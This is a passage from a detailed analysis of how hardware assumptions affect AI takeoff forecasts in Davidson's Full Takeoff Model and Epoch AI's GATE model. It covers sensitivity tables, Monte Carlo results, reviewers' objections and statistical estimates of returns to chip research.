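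His scenarios do give the size of the effect for the training requirement. Full automation arrives in 2038 with a requirement of about $10^{33}$ FLOP, in 2044 with $10^{36}$ and in 2050 with $10^{39}$, or about two years later for each order of magnitude. (The FLOP gap widens from three to four to six orders of magnitude across these scenarios, so they don't isolate the requirement perfectly.)

### Why the hardware settings have small effects

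The Full Takeoff Model ties chip progress to cumulative spending on chip research. With returns of 5, FLOP per dollar grows as the fifth power of that total. Davidson estimates that the total has recently grown by about 5% a year, so it equals roughly 20 years of current spending. If yearly spending suddenly starts to grow by 17% a year, the total's growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%.

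The table applies this rule to the years after the world wakes up to AI. It leaves out the physical limit and any help from AI, so the figures show the effect of human research spending alone.

| Yearly research spending after wake-up | Returns to hardware research | Gain in FLOP per dollar after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by 5% | 5 | 3.5× | 12× |
| Grows by 17% | 4.3 | 4.2× | 37× |
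| Grows by 17% | 5 | 5.3× | 67× |
| Grows by 17% | 7.1 | 11× | 390× |
| Doubles at once, then grows by 17% | 5 | 18× | 630× |

Raising the returns to hardware research from 4.3 to 7.1 adds 0.4 orders of magnitude after five years. The best-guess takeoff covers four orders of magnitude in about five years, or 0.8 a year, so this gain equals about six months of progress. Faster growth in research spending adds less than three months of progress over the same period. Both effects are much larger after ten years, so they matter more if the training requirement is high and automation is further away.

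A sudden doubling of the research budget has a larger effect, equivalent to about eight months after five years. Davidson thinks the budget could plausibly more than double quickly, and says his own forecast "feels a little slow". But he isn't sure the industry could use so much extra money productively.

The starting level of research spending barely matters in this model because progress depends on the growth of cumulative research, not its size in dollars. The starting level does affect how soon spending reaches the cap of 1% of world GDP. Davidson estimates that current hardware research spending is under \$100 billion a year, less than a tenth of the cap. If spending grows by 17% a year and the economy by 3%, spending will take more than 16 years to reach the cap.

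The *Takeoff speeds report* models the physical limit by reducing the returns by a constant amount for each order of magnitude of progress, until they reach zero at the limit. If chips start six orders of magnitude below the limit with returns of 2, the returns are down to 1 after three orders of magnitude. Davidson reports that the limit doesn't significantly affect the results as long as it is at least $10^{25}$ FLOP per dollar. He counts the computation that chips could do in a year of non-stop use, which is the same unit as *GATE*'s hardware efficiency. His threshold is the top of *GATE*'s range, and *GATE*'s default of $10^{23}$ is a hundred times lower.

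The effect of a lower limit depends on how much research happens before full automation. Suppose chips start at $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, roughly the value for a \$10,000 chip that performs $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, and that returns start at 5. If cumulative research doubles, chips improve 23-fold with a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP per dollar and 21-fold with a limit of $10^{23}$. If it grows tenfold, the gains are about 4,500-fold and 1,900-fold, respectively. A tenfold increase is possible late in a takeoff, when AI does much of the research, but by then little time is left for the difference to matter.

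### From a better chip design to a better data center

The model includes a delay between a chip's design and its commercial release, with a best guess of one year. The conservative value is 2.5 years, about the time it takes to build a new chip factory. The aggressive value is zero, for improvements that existing production lines can make almost immediately.

A reader asked Davidson whether the model allows for the time needed to make hundreds of thousands of copies of a new chip, and whether new chip factories could take longer than assumed because the companies that make their machines might have to build factories too. Davidson replied that the model has no separate setting for production, but that months or years still pass before a new chip supplies a significant fraction of the world's computing power. He agreed that factories could take longer, and that extra delays would make software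 more important relative to hardware, since better algorithms don't have to wait for new factories.

We can estimate the total delay from the equations in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which add each year's new chips to the existing stock and assume old chips never wear out. If FLOP per dollar grows by 25% a year and spending on chips by 22%, the average unit of computing power in the stock is 1/(0.25 + 0.22), or about 2.1, years old. With the one-year release delay, the stock reflects designs from about three years earlier. A breakthrough at the start of a three-year takeoff would therefore have only part of its effect by the end. Faster progress shortens the delay. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 1.2 years, the average age falls to about 1.3 years.

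The spending exponent, $\lambda$, adds another delay. Davidson calibrated his model to the historical ratio between chip progress and research growth, which equals $\lambda$ times the returns $r$ when research grows steadily. A lower $\lambda$ therefore requires a higher $r$ to match the same history, so the long-run forecast stays the same. But when research spending suddenly speeds up, a lower $\lambda$ delays the resulting chip progress, which slows takeoff. Davidson's rough best guess for $\lambda$ is two-thirds, compared with 0.14 in *GATE*.

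### Drawing all the parameters at random

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. For each parameter except the training requirement, half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The training requirement comes from the distribution in Cotra's Bio Anchors report. Davidson raised that distribution by one order of magnitude because his target, AI that can do all cognitive tasks, is more demanding than Cotra's.

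The draws are correlated. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research usually does too. High training requirements tend to come with wide FLOP gaps and slower growth in AI investment. If a draw implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the procedure keeps the training requirement and redraws the other parameters. This lowers the median FLOP gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

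A second version uses a lower distribution for the training requirement, with a median of about $10^{31}$ FLOP. The table gives both sets of results. The takeoff figures include only runs that reach full automation before 2100.

| Percentile | Full automation, standard version | Full automation, lower requirement | Takeoff in years, standard version | Takeoff in years, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
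| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

Lowering the median training requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by almost ten years, again about two years per order of magnitude, and shortens the median takeoff by about 14 months. This comparison isolates the training requirement, but no matching pair of runs isolates a hardware parameter. The wide spread in each column comes from all the parameters together, so it doesn't show how much hardware contributes.

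Hardware contributes a lot of the growth in these simulations. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time is 3.1 years for hardware (FLOP per dollar) and 2.9 years for software. Two years before, it is 1.2 years for both. One year before, it is 0.3 years for hardware and 0.2 years for software. The hardware parameters can still rank low because the ranking measures how much the result changes when a parameter varies within its range.

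Davidson gives hardware a smaller role in his slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*. He estimates that during takeoff, cheaper compute adds about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, more spending adds 0.3 and better algorithms add 0.8. At the combined rate of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, crossing a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude takes 2.7 years. Doubling the contribution from cheaper compute would shorten takeoff by about four months, while doubling the contribution from algorithms would shorten it by about a year.

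The slides and the simulations differ mainly in their initial rate of software progress. The slides use the past decade's trend, in which algorithms added about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The model uses a more cautious doubling time of 2.5 years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Hardware's share of progress therefore depends partly on what Davidson assumes about software.

### An earlier date and a slower takeoff

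A wider FLOP gap slows takeoff but brings full automation forward. The model's code calculates the training requirement for each level of automation from the requirement for full automation and the FLOP gap. The table uses this formula to show how much less training compute partial automation needs when full automation requires $10^{36}$ FLOP.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Requirement with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude | Requirement with a gap of 6 |
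|---|---|---|
| 6% (the world wakes up) | $10^{30.7}$ | $10^{28.0}$ |
| 20% (takeoff starts) | $10^{32}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| 50% | $10^{33.7}$ | $10^{32.6}$ |
| 100% | $10^{36}$ | $10^{36}$ |

With the wider gap, the world wakes up 2.7 orders of magnitude sooner, so spending on chips and research speeds up sooner. The gap moves the automation date and takeoff speed in opposite directions, so Davidson warns that a value that is aggressive for takeoff speed can be conservative for the date.

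One critic found an odd side effect of this formula by reading the code. Suppose we decide that full automation is a thousand times harder than we thought, while automating 20% of tasks is exactly as hard as before. The requirement for full automation then rises to $10^{39}$ FLOP, and the gap between the two requirements widens to seven orders of magnitude. In the model, wake-up now comes 2.4 years earlier, even though we learned nothing new about the easy tasks. The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements for easy tasks depend only on the requirement for automating 20% of tasks. With this change, takeoff under the harder settings lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

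Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched together below it too. He also says in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the distance from about 1% to 20% is probably at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. The model makes it half as large, because a larger distance would often imply that existing AI could already do far more than it does. When the critic adjusted the rewritten code to match Davidson's stated view, full automation came a little over two years earlier, a larger shift than most of the hardware settings produce in the hand calculations above.

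### Kokotajlo's settings

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who gave Davidson feedback on the report, encouraged readers to try their own values for the five or ten most important parameters. He lowered the training requirement from $10^{36}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. As optional changes, he doubled the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he considers closer to the evidence, and narrowed the FLOP gap from four orders of magnitude to two. With these settings, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress becomes explosive in mid-2028.

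Kokotajlo changed no hardware parameter, yet the modeled date came about 16 years earlier than Davidson's 2044. Kokotajlo lowered the training requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude, which would account for about 13 of those years at two years per order of magnitude. Of the other two changes, higher software returns make the date earlier and a narrower gap makes it later. This split is only a rough estimate, since Kokotajlo gave a single result for all three changes.

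Hardware progress also matters less when the training requirement is low, because bigger budgets can cover much of the needed increase in compute before research has time to improve chips. Davidson puts the largest training run at the time of his report at about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Kokotajlo's requirement was only five orders of magnitude above that, compared with 11.5 for Davidson's.

Kokotajlo noted that the result was close to a scenario he had written almost two years earlier, when $3 \times 10^{29}$ was already his median requirement. The agreement is weak evidence for the date because the most important input came from the same beliefs. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspects that people who build timeline models adjust their parameters until the answer looks reasonable. He notes that Davidson's 2043 estimate matched the prevailing mood. He is less suspicious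 of the takeoff estimate because there was no popular answer to match.

### Combined changes

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on Davidson's draft, a reviewer wrote that changing one parameter at a time is misleading if a parameter's effect depends on the values of the others. The reviewer asked for each parameter's average effect over all values of the rest, the effects of pairs of parameters, and each parameter's correlation with the results across the Monte Carlo runs. For hardware, useful pairs would include returns with research spending, and the physical limit with the training requirement.

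The fixed scenarios in the *Takeoff speeds report* show how much combinations of settings can change the length of takeoff. In the scenarios with medium timelines, takeoff lasts 27 years with conservative settings, 5 years with the best guesses and 0.4 years with aggressive settings. Davidson also ran these scenarios without AI's help in research and the economy, which lengthened takeoff to 46.5, 14 and 0.9 years. AI's help shortens takeoff by a factor of 1.7 in the conservative scenario and 2.8 in the best-guess one.

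Trent Kannegieter's review, which gives five arguments for longer timelines, has the same problem. One of his proposed changes delays automation by five years with the best-guess settings, but by less with the aggressive settings, because full automation then arrives much sooner. He agreed that he should have stated that the five-year figure assumed the best-guess settings.

The critic who rewrote the code also tested Davidson's claim that a slower takeoff means an earlier date. If tasks are hard to automate, the FLOP gap may be wider, but the remaining human tasks may also hold back research more, and extra runtime compute may be less useful. The critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, strengthened the research bottleneck and turned off runtime substitution. With these changes, takeoff was slower and full automation came later. Davidson's claim holds when only the gap changes,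 but evidence for a wider gap could easily be evidence for the other changes too.

Alexander looked for settings in the online version of the model that prevent explosive growth in hardware and software. He says that two parameters can do it, a severe penalty for parallel research and a strong research bottleneck, but that both need values that don't really match real-world economics. He describes the strong bottleneck as a value close to zero, but in Davidson's formula the bottleneck gets stronger as the value becomes more negative. At the default of −0.5, AI that automates half of all research tasks can speed up research at most eightfold. At the critic's −1.25, the maximum is about 3.5-fold. Alexander also found that the full set of conservative values prevents the explosion even with these two parameters back at their normal settings, so several smaller changes together are evidently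 enough.

### Objections to the structure of the model

Some objections concern the form of the model, so testing its parameters cannot settle them. The unnamed reviewer rated the model's multiplication of hardware by software a serious problem. The reviewer thinks software acts more like an exponent on hardware, so better algorithms help more in larger training runs.

The reviewer's evidence is a comparison of two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that underlies today's language models. As training compute grows, errors fall faster for the transformer. Each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 15-fold to keep up. Between $10^{24}$ and $10^{36}$ FLOP, this compounds to a factor of about 150 that the model would leave out. If the reviewer is right, each improvement in chips helps more when algorithms are better, and separate tests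 of hardware and software underestimate both. However, one comparison of two designs is weak evidence for a general law. Davidson lists the multiplication among the model's limitations in his slides.

The reviewer also expects new algorithmic tricks to bring full automation sooner than the model predicts, but thinks takeoff would be slower than predicted if the model's basic approach is right. Davidson averaged several estimates of the FLOP gap that the reviewer considers lower bounds. The reviewer would have used the largest, and thinks the true gap could exceed eight orders of magnitude.

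The reviewer also wanted the model to include the time companies need to put AI to use, and suggested testing it by starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions with what happened over the next ten years. Kannegieter worries about training data quality, which the model ignores. In an exchange with Davidson, he accepted that AI-generated data could help, but questioned whether it would represent the real world accurately.

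Davidson adjusts his own probabilities for some of these problems. He adds about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly, and otherwise expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations. Neither adjustment comes from a change in his view of chip research. His median remains three years, but his 10th to 90th percentile range is 0.3 to 20 years, compared with 0.8 to 12.5 years in the Monte Carlo.

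## Simulation results from GATE

Epoch AI's published results for GATE mostly concern economic growth and investment, with much less about automation dates. With the default settings, the model's planner does best by investing about \$25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is 125 times the \$200 billion that GATE takes as the world's actual starting investment in compute. The world economy then grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, report the \$25 trillion and 23% figures in *AI and explosive growth redux* and consider the growth rate far too high to be plausible.

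The planner invests this much because the payoff from full automation is so large. Workers worldwide earn about \$50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that after full automation. A planner who is certain that full automation is possible will spend heavily to reach it sooner.

In its launch post for *GATE*, Epoch AI put the default investment at 20% of world output, or nearly \$20 trillion. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho put it at 24%. They don't explain the difference, so the baseline for comparing other runs is uncertain by a few percentage points of world output.

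Epoch AI's launch post also reports that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The post doesn't give the values for "modest" returns. The claim also covers hardware and software together, and it is limited to most tasks, which take far less compute to automate than all tasks.

### Buying more chips instead of better ones

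Hardware assumptions should matter less in GATE than they would with fixed spending, because the planner can move money away from chip research. If chip research were half as productive, the planner could keep the old spending plan and accept slower progress, so the best new plan must be at least as good as that. However, the planner maximizes the value of consumption rather than automating as early as possible, so the best new plan might be to consume more now and automate later.

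When research returns are poor, the planner may spend less on research rather than more. If a given improvement in chips is worth as much as before, halving research productivity cuts the optimal research budget by about 55% at the default spending exponent. Chips then improve at 45% of their former pace, compared with 50% if spending had stayed the same. The planner spends more on research only if slower progress makes each further improvement much more valuable.

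GATE's extra costs for rapid expansion also reduce the benefit of better chips, and the planner's early spending makes those costs very high. According to the launch post, the planner may spend more than 10% of world output on compute, about 50 times the current level. With GATE's default starting level of $10^{28}$ FLOP a year of AI compute, raising yearly spending on chips from \$200 billion to \$11 trillion buys only 3.4 times as much new compute in the first year.

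A simplified version of GATE shows how this affects the automation date. In this version, the world spends \$11 trillion a year on chips, half of all compute goes to training, and algorithms improve at their default underlying rate. AI can do half of all tasks after a training run of about $5 \times 10^{30}$ effective FLOP, and all tasks after a run of $10^{34}$, assuming it can use the maximum runtime compute. The table gives the time needed to reach each point, calculated by hand in yearly steps.

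| Chip progress | Years until AI can do half of all tasks | Years until AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 16.0 |
| Default, ceiling $10^{21}$ | 4.4 | 12.5 |
| Default, ceiling $10^{23}$ | 4.4 | 12.3 |
| Default, ceiling $10^{25}$ | 4.4 | 12.3 |

Stopping chip progress altogether delays the halfway point, when AI can do half of all tasks, by about two months, but delays full automation by almost four years. Moving the ceiling across its whole range shifts full automation by only about ten weeks. If neither chips nor algorithms ever improved, AI could still reach the halfway point after about eight years. Epoch AI's claim about most tasks therefore follows largely from the enormous spending, and it provides little information about how hardware research affects the date of full automation.

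The four-year delay might be shorter in GATE itself, since the planner could respond by spending more than \$11 trillion a year, or longer if the planner decided to wait. The four-year estimate assumes a fixed budget, so it can't be used to determine which would happen.

### Planners who undervalue research or doubt automation

The two add-ons that weaken the planner's foresight indirectly test how the model responds to worse prospects. One of them uses a research wedge, the factor by which the planner underrates research. When Potlogea and Ho set this wedge to 10, investment in 2025 barely changed.

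This could mean that the planner easily makes up for poor research returns. A simpler explanation is that the reported figure is total AI investment, most of which may go to chips, so research funding could fall sharply without changing the total much. Potlogea and Ho don't report the split or what happened to the automation date.

A tenfold wedge may be much weaker than it sounds. In *GATE*, Epoch AI describes a planner who sees research spending as $I/\xi$ when it is actually $I$, where $\xi$ is the wedge. At the default spending exponent, dividing spending by ten lowers the growth that the planner expects by only 28%, and the best research budget then falls by about 31%.

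The equation in the paper doesn't match this description. It gives the effect of an extra research dollar on the growth rate of hardware efficiency, $g_H$, as

$$\frac{\partial g_H}{\partial I} = \theta \lambda H^{-\phi} \left(\frac{I}{\xi}\right)^{\lambda - 1}$$

Because $\lambda$ is less than 1, the final exponent is negative, so a larger wedge makes an extra dollar look *more* productive, by a factor of about 7 when $\xi$ is 10. In an appendix, Epoch AI instead describes a planner who underestimates the returns to research by the full factor $\xi$, which would cut the best research budget to about a fifteenth of its size. The result is hard to interpret without knowing which version the code uses.

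The paper and Epoch AI's documentation also differ on what happens after the planner has chosen. According to the paper, the simulation runs the mistaken planner's spending plan with the true effects of research. According to the documentation, the wedge also lowers the benefits of research to society, which would slow progress at any given level of spending. In either case the wedge applies equally to hardware and software, so the test can't isolate chip research.

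The uncertainty add-on has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner equal chances that automation would stop at 30% of tasks or reach 100%. Together with the wedge, this cut investment in 2025 from 24% of world output (about \$26 trillion) to around 15% (about \$16.5 trillion), which is still more than 80 times the starting investment in GATE.

Full automation is always possible in the simulation, so the planner's doubts about it are always wrong. The doubts end once AI has automated more than 30% of tasks, which takes a training run of about $2.4 \times 10^{29}$ effective FLOP, and the planner then invests accordingly. This uncertainty delays early spending, but the simulation can't show what would happen if investors remained doubtful throughout.

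Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with both of these add-ons and a third, which stops workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three, world output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year around full automation. In the default run, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks.

### No published hardware sweep

None of these simulations varies the returns to chip research, the ceiling or initial research spending on its own. In the paper, Epoch AI encourages other researchers to conduct sensitivity analyses. It lists a stagnation in hardware progress as a scenario users could explore, but doesn't report the result.

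The launch post promised a follow-up technical paper with a detailed analysis of the model's dynamics and predictions. Potlogea and Ho's June 2025 post covers growth and investment, but it has no sweep over the hardware settings either. These publications don't measure GATE's sensitivity to hardware assumptions, though a later study may have done so.

The online version of GATE lets anyone change the settings. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) described changing the FLOP gap and the training requirement, but no hardware parameter. When Fradkin narrowed the FLOP gap from 55% to 40% of the distance between the initial training run and the requirement, full automation came a bit later and the growth surge moved from 2027 to 2028. The narrower gap means AI needs 1.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute before it starts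 to automate additional tasks. Since this delayed the surge by only a year, effective compute seems to grow extremely fast in these runs.

Benzell raised the training requirement to its maximum of $10^{41}$ FLOP and still got 10% growth by 2030. This is partly because the FLOP gap widens with the requirement, so raising the requirement by 4.5 orders of magnitude adds only 2 orders of magnitude to the point at which automation starts to increase. Benzell complained that he couldn't enter any values that avoided a takeoff, which he thought a scenario tool should allow.

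### Solver errors and conflicting defaults

A user running the missing hardware tests would need to know how much of any change comes from the software that solves the model. The solver simulates 160 years and chooses five quantities for each year, so it has to find the 800 numbers that together give the best plan. Because it searches by small improvements, it can get stuck on a plan that is better than all similar plans but not the best overall.

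The published paper doesn't explain how Epoch AI avoids this problem, and its appendix still contains a drafting note at the relevant point suggesting that an explanation might be helpful. Elsewhere, Epoch AI describes two automatic checks. One solves the model again with a much simpler set of possible plans, and if the simple plan does better, the solver has probably gone wrong. The other changes how the model values very high consumption, because the solver can struggle when extra consumption hardly matters.

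Epoch AI advises particular caution with three parameters: how easily tasks can substitute for each other, how averse people are to risk, and the FLOP gap. None is a hardware parameter, but solver errors can occur with other parameters too. The recommended check, changing the settings slightly, is hard to apply to hardware. The hardware ceiling may shift full automation by only weeks, while GATE runs in one-year steps, so a tiny solver error could hide the real effect or be mistaken for one.

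The defaults are also confusing because the tables in the paper's appendix sometimes don't match the explanations below them. The last column shows how much each mismatch matters if all other parameters stay the same.

| Default | Table | Explanation | Effect of using the explanation's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ceiling | $10^4$ | $10^5$ | 0.15 orders of magnitude more software progress after ten years |
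| Starting software research | \$5 billion | \$10 billion | Software starts out improving by 77% a year instead of 70% |
| Spending exponent for software | 0.0625 | 0.14 | Software starts out improving by 70% a year instead of 12% |
| FLOP gap, as a share of the distance to full automation | 0.55 | 0.52 | Automation starts to increase 0.3 orders of magnitude later |

Most of these look like editing mistakes. For example, the \$10 billion figure appears above a calculation that gives \$5 billion (50,000 researchers at \$100,000 each). The exponent of 0.0625 is outside the allowed range in the same table. Epoch AI's scaling constant for software gives the intended 70% growth only with an exponent of 0.14 and a budget of \$5 billion.

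Someone who rebuilds the model from the paper could easily use the wrong value. Using $10^5$ instead of $10^4$ for the software ceiling adds more effective compute over ten years than raising the hardware ceiling from the bottom to the top of its range, which adds 0.11 orders of magnitude. Using the wrong exponent without changing the scaling constant lowers effective compute by 1.6 orders of magnitude. These errors could easily be larger than the hardware effects that a user wants to measure.

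The documentation also differs from the paper in how the planner updates its probabilities. In the documentation's example, the planner starts with a 50% chance that automation will stop at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will reach 100%. Once AI has automated more than half of all tasks, the documentation gives probabilities of 55% and 45% for the remaining two outcomes, while the paper's formula gives 60% and 40%.

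### Objections from reviewers and economists

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Ben Golub, an economist, wrote reviews of GATE that Epoch AI published. Greenblatt spent about three hours on his review and skimmed some sections. In *Comments from Ryan*, he writes that it wasn't clear to him how, in the model, returns to software research decline near their limits, how AI becomes better at research as training runs grow, or whether AI could change how fast the world builds chip factories. He calls the assumptions on these points "fatal" because he thinks they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or more capable than people.

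The paper addresses the question about limits by giving software the same kind of ceiling term as chips. The objection about factories is harder to dismiss, and it applies directly to the hardware settings. GATE keeps the cost of rapid expansion fixed however capable AI becomes, and this cost is the main reason better chips matter so little early on. If AI could build factories quickly, the same money would buy more chips, and more of each gain in chip efficiency would become extra compute.

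Greenblatt also had trouble with the online version, where one simulation never finished. The results for the 95th percentile scenario were much less aggressive than his own median view. He suspected that he disagreed with the model's structure in ways that changing parameters couldn't fix, but he wasn't sure, partly because of the website problems.

Golub was more positive and recommended publication. But in his review, which Epoch AI posted, he notes that the paper doesn't explain some of its functional forms (the equations chosen for each relationship), particularly those for the adjustment costs of ordinary capital. He also asks how the conclusions would change if the model's growth curves were logistic, meaning they look exponential until they near a limit.

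For chips, the form of the ceiling term matters more than the ceiling's position. GATE's term slows progress from the first year. A logistic curve would multiply growth by $1 - H/H^{\max}$, which stays close to 1 until chips are near the ceiling. With constant underlying growth and the default ceiling, chips improve 11.5-fold in ten years with GATE's equation and 15.6-fold with the logistic one. After 30 years, the gains are about 360-fold and 3,700-fold. A sweep that changed only the ceiling's position would not show this difference.

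Golub also thinks investment wedges could have large effects on timelines, and he urges Epoch AI to study them. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the research wedge had almost no effect on 2025 investment, but that doesn't rule out an effect on automation dates. Golub adds that firms may not underfund AI research, because they also ignore some of the risks it creates for others.

Most of the doubts that the economists Benzell and Fradkin raised on the podcast were about the headline numbers. Both put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell points out that average output would have to rise by that much across the whole economy, including manual work in poor countries, within two years. Both accept that AI may become very capable soon but doubt that the economy could reorganize so quickly.

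They also question whether GATE needs such a detailed account of chips and algorithms. Fradkin would replace it with a single relationship between investment and effective compute, because the detailed version depends on so many assumed equations. They think the weakest part of the model is the link between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do, which Epoch AI largely assumes. But Fradkin's simpler version couldn't be used to study how the returns to chip research affect the automation date.

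Benzell's main suggestion is to let users set the world's savings rate instead of having a planner choose how much to invest, since he finds the planner's choices unrealistic and confusing. This would also make the hardware assumptions easier to test, because total investment could no longer shift with every change in the returns to research or the hardware ceiling.

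## Statistical estimates of hardware research returns and spending

The calculations and simulations above measure how strongly each hardware assumption affects a forecast. Estimates of these assumptions' values come from a few decades of data on chip prices and research budgets.

### Where the 5.2 comes from

Davidson got his figure for the returns to hardware research from one division:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth of FLOP per dollar}}{\text{growth of cumulative research spending}} = \frac{28\%}{5.4\%} \approx 5.2$$

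The numerator is the yearly improvement in the price-performance of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, between 2006 and 2022. Davidson took it from the data behind Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. The denominator is the growth of cumulative semiconductor research spending, adjusted for inflation. Cumulative spending is the right denominator if the spending exponent $\lambda$ is 1, because $H^{\phi}$ then rises in proportion to it under the law of motion, so each doubling of cumulative spending produces $1/\phi$ doublings of chip efficiency.

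The *Takeoff speeds report* repeats the division for other periods.

| Period | Returns | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |

The ends of the 4.3 to 7.1 range are estimates for two other periods, so the range is not a margin of error. Those two estimates rest on only three values of FLOP per dollar (for 1970, 2008 and 2018), which Davidson read off the appendix to Cotra's report. The GPU estimate uses better price data, but its spending series stops in 2015, and Davidson extended it at its recent growth rate. The GPU estimate also divides by the growth rate of cumulative spending, which is only 5.4% a year, so small errors in that rate matter. The returns would be 4.4 if the rate were one percentage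 point higher and 6.4 if it were one point lower.

The spending data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020), which also makes its own estimate for Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. The paper divides research spending by the wage of a skilled worker to approximate the number of researchers, and finds that the same doubling took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. A doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year, and an 18-fold rise over 43 years is growth of 6.7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second again gives returns of about 5.2. The agreement is limited evidence because both estimates use much of the same spending data, and transistors per chip are not the same as FLOP per dollar. Still, chip research has clearly been productive compared with research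 in general, since the same economists' figure for the whole US economy is about 0.32, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*.

The result also depends on whose research counts. Davidson reports that Nvidia's research budget grew by 14% a year between 2005 and 2021. Using that as the input for GPUs would give returns of 28 divided by 14, or 2. Nvidia's budget alone is too narrow, because the company's chips also depend on research at TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the lithography machines. The whole semiconductor industry may be too broad, because much of its research goes into memory, phone chips and other products. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring research returns, treats the choice of input as a problem that current techniques mostly can't solve. It cites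 critics who found that Bloom and colleagues' results, particularly for Moore's law, change under other reasonable choices.

### Two exponents and one ratio

If chips improve by a steady 27.5% a year while research spending grows by a steady 5.3%, a $\lambda$ of 1 with a difficulty exponent $\phi$ of 0.19 fits the record perfectly. So does a $\lambda$ of 0.14 with a $\phi$ of 0.027, or any other pair with the same ratio. In each case, rising spending speeds progress up exactly as much as rising difficulty slows it down. Both effects are present every year, so the record can't be used to estimate them separately.

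Erdil and colleagues show how severe this problem is in Bloom and colleagues' series for the US economy, where research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. The 67 yearly observations are therefore worth only about three for telling the exponents apart. Erdil and colleagues' fit gives a $\lambda$ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a difficulty exponent of 5.42 (standard error about 2.5). The ratio of $\lambda$ to the difficulty exponent is estimated much more precisely, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), once they drop the fits in which more research slows progress.

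A further test could not rule out that $\lambda$ is zero, which would mean that research effort made no difference. Few people would believe that chip research has no effect on chips, but evidence for an effect has to come from somewhere other than these time series.

Every pair with the right ratio gives the same forecast if research spending keeps growing at its past rate. If spending surges, the forecast also depends on the separate values, as in the hand calculations above.

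### What a chess program adds

Separating the exponents requires data in which effort and results did not closely track each other. Erdil and colleagues found their best such record in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each new version improves its playing strength, and they test every proposed change on a shared platform that logs the number of tests.

The survey converts playing strength into computing time saved, treating a gain of roughly 100 rating points as a halving of the computation. It measures research effort by the number of tests per day. The data cover 2013 to 2024 and include 255 observations of efficiency. The statistical model allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began evaluating positions with a small neural network.

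The fit gives a $\lambda$ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and a difficulty exponent of 0.48 (0.07), so the returns are 0.83 (0.15). A shortcut like Davidson's, which divides one growth rate by another, gives 55% / 23%, or 2.4, almost three times as high.

The shortcut of dividing growth rates to estimate returns fails because it assumes that growth has already settled into a balance between rising spending and rising difficulty. Settling takes about $1/(\lambda \times \text{growth of research effort})$. That is 11 years for Stockfish, as long as the whole data record. For chip research that grows by 5.4% a year, it is 19 years if $\lambda$ is 1, 46 years if $\lambda$ is 0.4 and 132 years if $\lambda$ is 0.14. A forecaster who assumes a very low $\lambda$ therefore can't also rely on returns estimated this way.

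The table recalculates Davidson's GPU estimate for lower values of $\lambda$. Progress then follows cumulative $I^{\lambda}$ instead of cumulative dollars, and the survey gives a formula for $\phi$ given $\lambda$. The table applies this formula with two simplifications. Yearly spending growth falls evenly from 10% in 1970 to 4% in 2000 and then stays there, which is close to Davidson's description. Chips improve by 61% a year until 2006 and 28% a year from then until 2022. The last two columns start from *GATE*'s 27.5% growth and leave out the ceiling.

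| $\lambda$ | $\phi$ that fits the record | Returns | Ten-year gain in chip efficiency, constant spending | Ten-year gain, ten times the spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 9× | 16,000× |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 3.5 | 11× | 160× |
| 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.7 | 12× | 27× |

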